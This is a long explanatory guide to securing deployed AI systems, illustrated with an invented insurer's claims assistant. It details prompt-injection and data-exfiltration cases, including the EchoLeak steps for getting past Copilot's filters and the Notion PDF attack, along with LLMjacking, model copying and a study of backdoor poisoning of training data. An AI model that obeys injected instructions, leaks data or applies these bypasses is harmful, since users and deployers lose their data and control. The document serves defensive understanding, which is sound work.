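# Information security for AI systems: testing, data flows, vendor connections and incident response

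## What is an AI system made of, and how does that change its security?

Information security is the practice of protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. Confidentiality means only authorised people and programs can read the information. Integrity means nobody can change the information, or the system that handles it, without authorisation. Availability means authorised users can access it when they need it. A threat is anything that could harm one of these, from a criminal group to a fire in a data centre. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. A control is a measure that removes a vulnerability or limits the damage, such as a password check or a backup.

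The stated aims of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* are also confidentiality, integrity and availability. The project adapts the US standards agency's general catalogue of controls to AI. (The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write that instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) The things to protect now include training data and model weights, which most software does not have.

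An AI system consists of a model and the prompts, data stores, tools, software and vendor services that make it usable. For example, staff at an invented insurer use a claims assistant. The assistant retrieves claim files and incoming emails, calls a language model hosted by vendor A, and can query the customer database and send email. A classifier sorts the incoming emails by type, and vendor C handles its inference (running a trained model on an input to get an output). Vendor B, which provides monitoring, receives a record of every interaction.

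### The path of a request

A claims handler at the fictional insurer asks the assistant whether a customer has sent in a repair invoice and what the insurer owes. That question is the user input. The insurer's application puts a system prompt before it, which contains the insurer's standing instructions on the assistant's job, its limits and the tools it may use.

The application then looks for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An indexing program has already cut the claim files and emails into passages and converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The application converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The index is in effect a second copy of the claim files, so it needs the same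 access rules as the originals. Otherwise a handler could use the assistant to retrieve a file that they can't open in the claims system. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists theft of stored embeddings and unauthorised writing to the index among the risks at this stage.

The system prompt, question and passages now go to vendor A as one sequence of tokens, called the model's context. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) defines a token as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a smaller fragment. The model uses its weights, which are numbers set by training, to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoder picks one token. That token is added to the context, and the calculation starts again.

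The result may be prose or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function such as a database query. The model at vendor A has no access to the insurer's database. The insurer's application parses the request and runs it with the insurer's credentials, so a bad tool call can do only what those credentials permit. An AI system whose model chooses and carries out actions this way is an agent. Hydari and Iqbal write one round as S → Y → A → O → S′. The system's state S leads to an output Y, the application parses Y into an action A, the action returns an observation O, and O becomes part of the next state S′. A query result therefore also enters the context and can influence the next action.

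Memory is whatever the system keeps from one round or session to the next. The invented assistant keeps only the current conversation. Other systems store notes for months, and a false note planted once can affect many later sessions. The last part is the output, which here is an answer on the handler's screen or an email to the customer. Each interaction also leaves a stored record, called the trace. CoSAI recommends that a trace include the time, the identity of the user or program, the full prompt and answer, the model version, the retrieved documents and the tool calls. An investigator needs all of these, but storing them means that vendor B holds a copy of much of what the assistant has handled.

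| Component | Who runs it | Credential | What the credential opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims application | Insurer | Staff sign-in | The assistant |
| Index of claim files and emails | Insurer | Index service account | Every indexed passage |
| Language model | Vendor A | API key A | Paid model calls on the insurer's account |
| Customer database | Insurer | Database service account | Queries on customer records |
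| Claims mailbox | Insurer | Mail token | Incoming mail, and sending in the insurer's name |
| Email classifier | Vendor C | API key C | Paid calls to the classifier |
| Trace store | Vendor B | Upload key; staff sign-in | Adding traces; reading them |

*Components and credentials of the invented insurer's claims assistant.*

An experiment by the security company Dragos suggests that prompts, like databases, need protection. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that from July to November 2026 Dragos planted traceable credentials and web links, each used only once, in roughly two million prompts and watched for anyone using them. Attackers had been copying traffic inside three inference providers for months. In some cases the thief tried the planted cloud keys within hours, and some of those keys came from requests the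 provider had rejected before any model ran.

### From acquisition to retirement

A live request involves only some of the assets that need protection. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, covers the whole life of a system with 13 principles in five phases. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists the phases as secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The table uses six slightly finer stages to show more clearly which assets exist at each stage. It assumes that the invented insurer built its email classifier by fine-tuning an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own past emails.

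| Stage | Assets that exist | At the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire or collect | Datasets, downloaded models, vendor contracts | Past emails; the base model for the classifier |
| Train or adapt | Labels, training code, new weights, system prompts | Email labels; the classifier's weights |
| Test | Test cases, results, lists of known weaknesses | Sample claims, perhaps with real customer details |
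| Deploy | Credentials, tool permissions, indexes, settings | The accounts and keys in the table above |
| Operate | Live prompts, memory, outputs, traces | Claims conversations; traces at vendor B |
| Retire | Backups, old weights, old traces, keys nobody has revoked | Leftover data at vendors A, B and C |

A system can go through these stages more than once. If vendor A replaces its model with a newer version, the insurer has a changed system and should test it again, even though it has altered none of its own code. Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)* summarises the ETSI standard, which expects organisations to treat major updates as significant system changes. It also expects them to dispose securely of models, datasets and configuration at the end of a system's life, or transfer them. That last duty would be awkward for the invented insurer because most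 of this material is on other companies' machines.

### Who is responsible for what

The provider develops or hosts a model or AI service, and the deployer uses it in its own organisation or product. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides the duties between them across five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model.

With a hosted model, like the one at vendor A, the provider trains or supplies the model, runs the servers and secures the interface. The deployer chooses the model, designs the application around it, decides what data goes in and controls what the tools can reach. When AI is built into bought software, such as an assistant in an office suite, the provider also designs the application and its safety systems. The customer still has to classify its data, configure the product and train its staff. CoSAI identifies the customer's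 limited visibility into the model's behaviour and training data as a risk of this arrangement.

A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own or rented machines is responsible for nearly all of the system's security, and CoSAI marks all five layers as "customer-owned". That label overstates the deployer's control over the model layer, because the deployer can test the weights or decline to use them but cannot redo or fully inspect training that someone else carried out. Responsibility for the invented insurer's classifier is split. Vendor C is responsible for the servers, the insurer is responsible for the emails it used in fine-tuning, and the publisher of the base model may have no contract with either.

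CoSAI says each component should have exactly one accountable party. Yet its matrix marks many layers as "shared", which is consistent with that rule only if the parties split each shared layer into smaller duties with one owner each. The framework includes an example of such a split, for an incident in which prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions) causes a chatbot to expose personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it. The platform provider is accountable for isolation between customers, the application developer for input checks and limits on data access, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. The invented insurer both built and deployed its assistant, so it would be accountable for the duties of both the application developer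 and the deploying organisation.

This is an industry framework, and contracts and law can divide responsibility differently. Outsiders may not care how it is divided. CoSAI cites a Canadian ruling that made an airline pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy.

### Three differences from ordinary software

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. A web form that looks up a name in a database should use a parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the name separately. The database then never treats the name as a command, whatever somebody types. A language model has no such separation. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The article gives the example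 of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. At the invented insurer, the system prompt and an email from a stranger reach vendor A's model through the same channel.

Developers can label the untrusted part of the input and train models to give the deployer's instructions priority. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but regards them as imposing a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. If that is right, it is safer to put effort into ordinary code that limits what the system can do after the model has gone wrong.

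The second difference is that the classifier's behaviour comes mainly from its training data. A reviewer who reads every line of its code will learn little about how it sorts emails, because that depends on weights learned from the data. Someone able to relabel the insurer's past emails could change the classifier without touching the code. ETSI's standard includes poisoned data among the risks that traditional software does not have, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. A compromised model may have no faulty line of code to correct, and CoSAI's remedies include going back to an earlier version or retraining the model on cleaned data.

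Lastly, the same input can give different outputs. Part of this is deliberate, since decoders often pick the next token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token. Outputs can still vary at that setting. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued by saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

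The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and batch size affects the order of the additions. Other customers' traffic can therefore change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes the batch effect as present in production systems.

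Thinking Machines tested a fix that forces the additions into a fixed order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A deployer that runs its own model can choose to accept this slowdown, but the customer of a hosted model usually cannot control how the provider batches requests. The fix also would not make a whole agent repeatable because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, no model setting can keep a live database from changing between runs.

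This matters most for security when a small change in wording leads to a different action. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support example, the system may respond to the same message with a clarifying question in one run and a recommendation to escalate in another. A tester therefore learns little from seeing an attack fail once. An investigator also cannot count on recreating an incident by resending the prompt, and CoSAI advises keeping the raw output.

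### What stays the same

An AI system still includes a great deal of ordinary computing around the model. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* calls the security of AI systems "closely intertwined" with the security of the infrastructure they run on, and NIST starts from its existing controls instead of writing a new set.

Figures on breaches in general support that choice. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report drew on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026). Attackers first got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches (Verizon, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026) and through credential abuse in 13% (eSecurity Planet, *2026 Verizon DBIR*). The 13% leaves out breaches in which attackers abused credentials only after getting in. Once inside, attackers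 often seek wider permissions, and 83% of the incidents in which they gained them involved no software flaw. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* links this finding to misconfiguration, excessive permissions and misused credentials.

Vendors also affect security. Verizon found that a third party was involved in 48% of breaches. Many of the weaknesses were known and fixable. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack, and that the median time to a full repair had risen from 32 to 43 days.

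These incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025 and come from organisations of every kind, so they do not give an incident rate for AI systems. Cases from autumn 2026 do show attackers using the same methods against AI companies and their customers. Intruders reportedly took access secrets and billing data from the inference company Fireworks (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A breach at the coding tool OpenCode may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of its users (The Hacker News, 2026, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*). The attackers' pace has changed more than their targets. One AI-assisted campaign reportedly collected over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers in ten days (Fadilpašić, 2026, *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000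 servers*).

Some thieves want the model access itself. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, describes hackers harvesting AI access tokens for LLMjacking, which means stealing access to paid language models to use or resell it. Even a thief with no interest in insurance claims would therefore have reason to steal the invented insurer's key for vendor A.

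## How can a deployed AI system be attacked?

The attack surface of an AI system is every point where an attacker can put something in or take something out. At the invented insurer, these points include the assistant's question box, the claims mailbox, the index, the customer database and the connections to vendors A, B and C. Many attacks need no break-in, since anyone who knows the mailbox's address can send text that the model will read. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) therefore treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents. They tell operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction it receives, and to have other software check its output before anything runs.

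### Prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the malicious text into the system. Anyone with a web browser can try this on a public chatbot. The text might get the model to reveal its system prompt, break its rules or produce a tool call that the deployer never intended. Only staff can use the invented insurer's assistant, so a direct attacker would be an employee or someone with a stolen sign-in. The attack would be useful to them if the assistant's database account can read records that the employee's own account cannot.

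An indirect attacker doesn't need access to the assistant. Suppose a stranger emails the insurer about a claim and hides instructions in the message, perhaps as white text on a white background. The indexing program stores the email like any other. Days later, a handler asks about the claim, and the application sends the hidden instructions to vendor A along with the handler's question and some claim files. If the model follows the instructions, it may produce one tool call that looks up other customers and another that emails their details to the stranger. The insurer's application runs both calls with the insurer's credentials.

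Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer privileges can trick it into using its own on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a flaw, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to work out what an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools, and to treat that as the possible damage.

An attack can cause harm without stealing anything. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent instead followed instructions in an email planted in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

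Labels in the context, such as those that mark the user's message or the model's own reasoning, do not reliably stop these attacks. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse". One reason may be that models give more weight to a text's style than to its label, so text written like a model's private reasoning can pass for it. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found this in an experiment reported by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). When the researchers reworded such attacks to remove the style but keep the meaning, the average success rate in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%.

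### Poisoned documents and memory

A poisoned document stays in the system and can affect many users. The attacker must be able to add or change something the indexing program will copy, such as a public wiki page, a shared folder or an email. The application then retrieves the planted passage whenever a question is similar enough to it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite research in which a few planted documents were enough to steer a system's answers.

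The document doesn't need to contain instructions to mislead the assistant. Someone could send the invented insurer an email that looks like an internal notice of a new payout limit. If the assistant retrieves it as company guidance, handlers will get a wrong figure, and a filter that searches for hidden commands won't catch the email because it contains none. The insurer could prevent this by keeping its guidance in a separate index that incoming mail cannot enter, though it would still have to check who can edit that guidance.

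If an agent saves an attacker's instructions in its memory, it may keep following them after someone deletes the original email. The hypothetical assistant doesn't save notes, so an attacker would have to get it to retrieve the planted text every time.

Ordinary files can also serve as memory. Willison describes an attack on Copilot for Word in which Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document. When a user later gave Copilot that document as source material, Copilot could copy the instructions into the new document, which then infected the next one. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before Måløy published in July 2026, but no available measure covered the whole class of attack.

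### Tools and connectors

To misuse a tool, an attacker must influence a tool call that the software behind the tool does not check properly. In June 2026 hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link them to a new email address. Willison points out that this hardly counts as prompt injection, because the hackers simply asked. Meta had let the bot skip most of the account-recovery process. Ordinary code that checked whether the person asking owned the account would have stopped them, whatever the model produced.

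Tools can also have the same flaws as any other program. If a tool pastes the model's text into a system command or a file path, an attacker who controls that text may be able to run programs or read files outside the intended folder. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found, across 11 agent frameworks, 19 flaws that let attackers run their own code.

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. An MCP server gives the application a list of tools with descriptions, which the application usually puts into the model's context. Whoever runs the server can therefore use a tool's description to give the model instructions, even if the user never runs that tool. A server with an honest operator can also pass on malicious text, such as a bug report written by a stranger. Servers often hold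 access tokens for the services behind them, so someone who breaks into one may get into several accounts. When Notion, a workspace app, let its agents connect to GitHub, Gmail and Jira this way, Willison (2025) objected that it left the decision to end users who were unlikely to understand the threat.

An attack on the coding tool Cline shows how a single malicious text can affect systems beyond the AI agent that reads it. Cline used an agent that could run commands to sort problem reports from the public. The researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could write a report title that made the agent install a package of the attacker's choosing. The agent had no access to the keys for publishing new versions, but it shared a store of temporary files with the nightly release job, which did. An attacker could plant a program in that store and wait for the release job to load it. Cline did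 not act promptly on Khan's warning, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version of the product, which did nothing worse than install another agent program.

### Why some agents can leak everything they read

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an agent that has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Schneier quotes the list in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by reading the private data and sending it out. The theft fails if any of the three is missing, although an agent with only the first two could still delete files or give false answers.

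| System | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notion's agent | Workspace pages | An uploaded PDF | Web search tool |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Emails, files and chats | An email from outside | An image that the browser loads |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | Gmail inbox | An email from outside | Web browsing |
| The invented insurer's assistant | Claim files, customer database | Emails from claimants | Email tool |

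*The three capabilities in three real systems, as they stood when researchers attacked them in 2025, and one invented system.*

Notion released its agents on 18 September 2025, and Abi Raghuram of the security company CodeIntegrity published an attack on them the next day. Raghuram made a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report but also contained instructions in white text on a white background. When a user asked for a summary, the agent read a client list in the workspace and joined the names and revenue figures into one string. It then added the string to a web address on a server that the attacker controlled. Notion's search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so the agent sent the data to the server by "searching" for that address. Both the user and the agent had permission to read the client list, so access rules alone would not have stopped the theft.

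Notion improved its detection of hidden instructions and began asking users to approve suspicious or model-generated links, according to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025). It also let administrators turn off web access. Willison had suggested a simpler fix, stopping the search tool from accepting web addresses. That would have closed this route but not routes through the connectors.

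EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their emails, files and chats. The attacker needed only to send an employee an email. The employee did not have to open it or click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. To make that likely, the researchers at Aim Labs wrote one long message that a retrieval system would cut into many passages, each introduced as a guide to a different office topic. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how they got past Microsoft's safeguards:

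1. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The researchers worded the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI.
2. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
3. A link would still have needed a click. The researchers had the model produce an image instead, with the stolen data in the image's web address, because browsers load images automatically.
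4. The browser accepted images only from approved domains. One of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address, so the service passed the data on to the attacker.

The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including chat history and retrieved files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says that Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed by Microsoft in July 2024, that worked in a similar way but required the user to click a link.

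Ravia believes that no setting available to Microsoft's customers would have prevented EchoLeak. Customers may also be unable to see such a theft. In an attack called ShadowLeak, a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring might have recorded nothing. ShadowLeak was also a demonstration by researchers, not a known crime, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

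### Extracting training data and copying models

Models memorise some of their training text, especially passages that appeared many times. To extract it, an attacker needs either a copy of the weights or the ability to send many queries. The attacker prompts the model with the likely beginning of a record, collects many continuations and picks out those that look memorised, for example those to which the model assigns unusually high probability. The extracted text may include personal details, passwords or copyrighted material.

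The invented insurer's email classifier sorts emails into categories and does not generate text, so it cannot reproduce a customer's email. It might still reveal whether a particular email was in its training data, because models tend to assign higher confidence to examples they were trained on. Researchers demonstrated this attack, called membership inference, well before language-model agents existed. If the insurer trained the classifier only on emails about injury claims, an attacker who found that an email was in the training data would learn that its sender had made such a claim. The insurer could reduce the risk by having vendor C return the category without a confidence score. The claim files are safer in this respect, because the assistant retrieves them when needed and vendor A's model was not trained on them. An attacker could obtain them more easily through prompt injection.

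Copying a model also takes many queries. The attacker sends inputs, records the outputs and trains another model to reproduce them. The provider loses part of what it spent on development, and the attacker gets a model to experiment on in private. Someone with a copy of the insurer's classifier could rewrite a fraudulent email until the copy sorted it into a category that staff rarely check, then send it to the insurer.

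A model's step-by-step reasoning is particularly useful for training a copy, which is one reason some providers hide it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent customers the reasoning encrypted, so that customers could return it with a later request. Willison reports that in 2026 researchers passed a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company and got the weaker model to write it in plain text. This worked because each company used one encryption key for a whole family of models. After the researchers reported the attack, they could no longer repeat it.

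### Exhausted budgets, open servers and stolen access

An attacker who can only submit requests can also make a system too slow or expensive to use. Each request might call for a very long answer, retrieve many documents or send an agent into a loop of tool calls. The system then runs out of computing capacity or quota, or the deployer runs up a large bill, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun call "Denial of Cash". At the invented insurer, each email in a flood would trigger a call to vendor C's classifier. Limits on requests, answer length and tool calls per task contain the cost, but if they are too low, attackers can use them to shut out real customers.

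Companies that run their own models need serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests over a network. Some popular serving programs accept requests from anyone unless the operator turns on authentication. A stranger who finds a server without authentication can use it for free. If the software also has a flaw that lets outsiders run code, the stranger may be able to take the weights, other users' prompts and any keys on the machine. Attackers search for these servers. Pillar Security set up a decoy that looked like exposed AI infrastructure and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days around the turn of 2026. Some came from a campaign looking for MCP servers. The decoy measured attackers' interest, but it could not show how many real servers they broke into.

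LLMjacking exploits either an open server or a stolen credential. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented cases to mid-2024. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases that Google's threat analysts and its incident-response company Mandiant investigated. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million in total at some organisations before they cut off access.

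Attackers who steal access to language models typically start with an API key, a cloud credential or a hijacked session. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that some found valid credentials in public code repositories. Once inside, attackers look for wider permissions and more credentials. In several cases they switched on language models that the victim had never used, so even a company without any AI project can be a victim. They then use the access themselves or sell it through a gateway that combines many stolen accounts. One gateway sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, and a single victim paid almost $1 million for the computing.

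In one case the thieves made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. The invented insurer's few claims handlers could never produce that much traffic, so it could set an alarm far below that rate. Sugue's recommended measures include spending caps, quotas for each model and keys that work only with certain models. A billing alert alone may come too late, since charges can build up within hours. Blocking a single account may not be enough either, since one attacker kept creating and deleting accounts to avoid controls.

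### Defences and their limits

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. At the hypothetical insurer, the application would turn off the email tool once a claimant's email entered the context, so handlers would have to send replies themselves. It would also allow database queries only about that claimant. A malicious email could still distort the assistant's answer about the sender's own claim. Cline's case shows that a component with few permissions can be dangerous if it shares storage with one that has many.

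A more flexible design separates the reading of untrusted text from the power to act. David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on such designs. In a simple version, one model call sees only the handler's question and plans the steps. Another reads the claimant's email but has no tools, and must return its findings in fixed fields such as an invoice number, a date and an amount. Ordinary code checks the fields and carries out the plan. A sentence hidden in the email is not passed on, because it does not fit any of the fields. However, the attacker can still supply a false amount. The design also works poorly for open-ended tasks, because an agent cannot plan every step in advance if the next one depends on what an email says.

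Restricting outbound traffic addresses the third part of the trifecta. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached most individual ChatGPT users in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data out. Willison approves of it because it relies on fixed rules rather than another model's judgement. Lockdown Mode does not keep malicious text out of the context, so an attacker may still corrupt an answer.

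Lists of approved destinations often have gaps. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form could record data placed in its web address. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, so researchers had the agent upload files there with the attacker's key. The invented insurer could let its assistant email only addresses in the customer database, but a thief who was also a customer could still receive other customers' data. The application would need to check whose data was in the message as well as who would receive it.

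Human approval works best when requests are rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. The company then paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because the code was not theirs, and Anthropic was making the case for an automatic alternative. Even so, the decline within a session suggests that frequent requests wear people down. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so it may be better to ask for approval of a whole plan, or of the few actions that can't be undone.

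Filters check a model's input for attacks or its output for suspicious content. They stop crude attempts, but attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, and David C warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. EchoLeak got past both an input filter and an output filter. Attackers can also get around lists of safe commands. A Snowflake data agent ran one common command without asking for permission, and researchers found a way to put a harmful command inside it.

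### Can training fix prompt injection?

AI companies have made models much more resistant to prompt injection. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a model to attack its browser agent. The attacking model tries an injection in a simulator, sees how the agent reasons and responds, and revises the attack before submitting it. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. OpenAI can see the agent's reasoning, which it hides from outsiders, so it hopes to find new attacks before criminals do.

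Anthropic combines training with a classifier that checks each tool call. In a July 2026 test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with this protection. Separately, about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails trying to extract a secret from an assistant running on an earlier Claude model, and none succeeded.

Schneier took the opposite view in September 2025, writing that no agent was secure against these attacks. His evidence is now dated, because the Notion demonstration used Claude Sonnet 4 and later models have done far better. But his underlying objection still stands, because models continue to receive instructions and data in the same stream. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell expect defenders to keep patching one attack after another unless models learn to tell reliably who wrote each part of their input.

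Willison accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but would not rely on training where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. The limits of the July test support his caution. It covered 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each, and the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, whereas a determined attacker would develop them against the model in use.

Some attacks also work without persuading the model of anything. In August 2026 Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to unpack an archive and run code that silently loaded a malicious file from the archive. He put the success rate at 80%. In some runs the model detected the problem and issued a command to stop the malicious program, but a classifier blocked that command. The model had not followed any hidden instructions, so training it to ignore them would not have helped. Rehberger recommends running agents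 in an isolated environment with restricted network access and no valuable credentials.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and Anthropic says its system "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes. They still disagree about how much access a deployer can safely give a model that fails very rarely. Suppose an attack on the hypothetical insurer worked once in 1,000 attempts. If each attempt were independent, someone who sent 1,000 emails would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. If the assistant could email out the whole customer database, one success would be enough to leak it. The insurer cannot retrain vendor A's model, but it can make sure that no single email gives a stranger access to more than one claim.

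## What can be compromised before a system is deployed?

An attacker can compromise a system before it is deployed. The hypothetical insurer's email classifier depends on its training data, the downloaded file that holds its base model, and the software libraries that load and serve it, all of which existed before it sorted any email. Limits on what a deployed assistant can do don't prevent malicious code from running on a developer's laptop and copying the keys before deployment.

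### Poisoned training data

Training-data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. It changes the model's weights, whereas a poisoned retrieval document affects the model only while the document is in the context. Crude poisoning makes a model worse overall, and its developers will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass them.

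An outsider might be able to poison the hypothetical insurer's training data by email. Over a year, the attacker sends many harmless messages containing the same unusual reference line. Staff correctly label them as routine correspondence, and the classifier learns to associate the line with that label. The attacker then puts the line in a fraudulent claim, hoping that the classifier will send it to a queue that few people check.

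Earlier work on large language models usually expressed the amount of poisoned text an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If the percentage is what matters, large models are fairly safe, because 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

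The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

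The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and the backdoored models ended training with rises above 200.

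Two further experiments had similar results. In one, the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In the other, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, and the model still behaved normally without the trigger. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface showed the same pattern.

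These results do not show that 250 web pages can take over a commercial chatbot. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions in particular situations. They also did not check whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on that question inconclusive. In their German experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Their largest model was also small compared with today's leading ones.

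The invented insurer's classifier is a different kind of model with a different task, so the figure of 250 is not a safety threshold for it. The insurer still can't assume that a large number of clean emails will offset a small number of bad ones. It could cap the number of training emails from any one sender and search for phrases that almost always occur with a single label. It should also keep an exact copy of the training set, so that it can remove bad examples and retrain.

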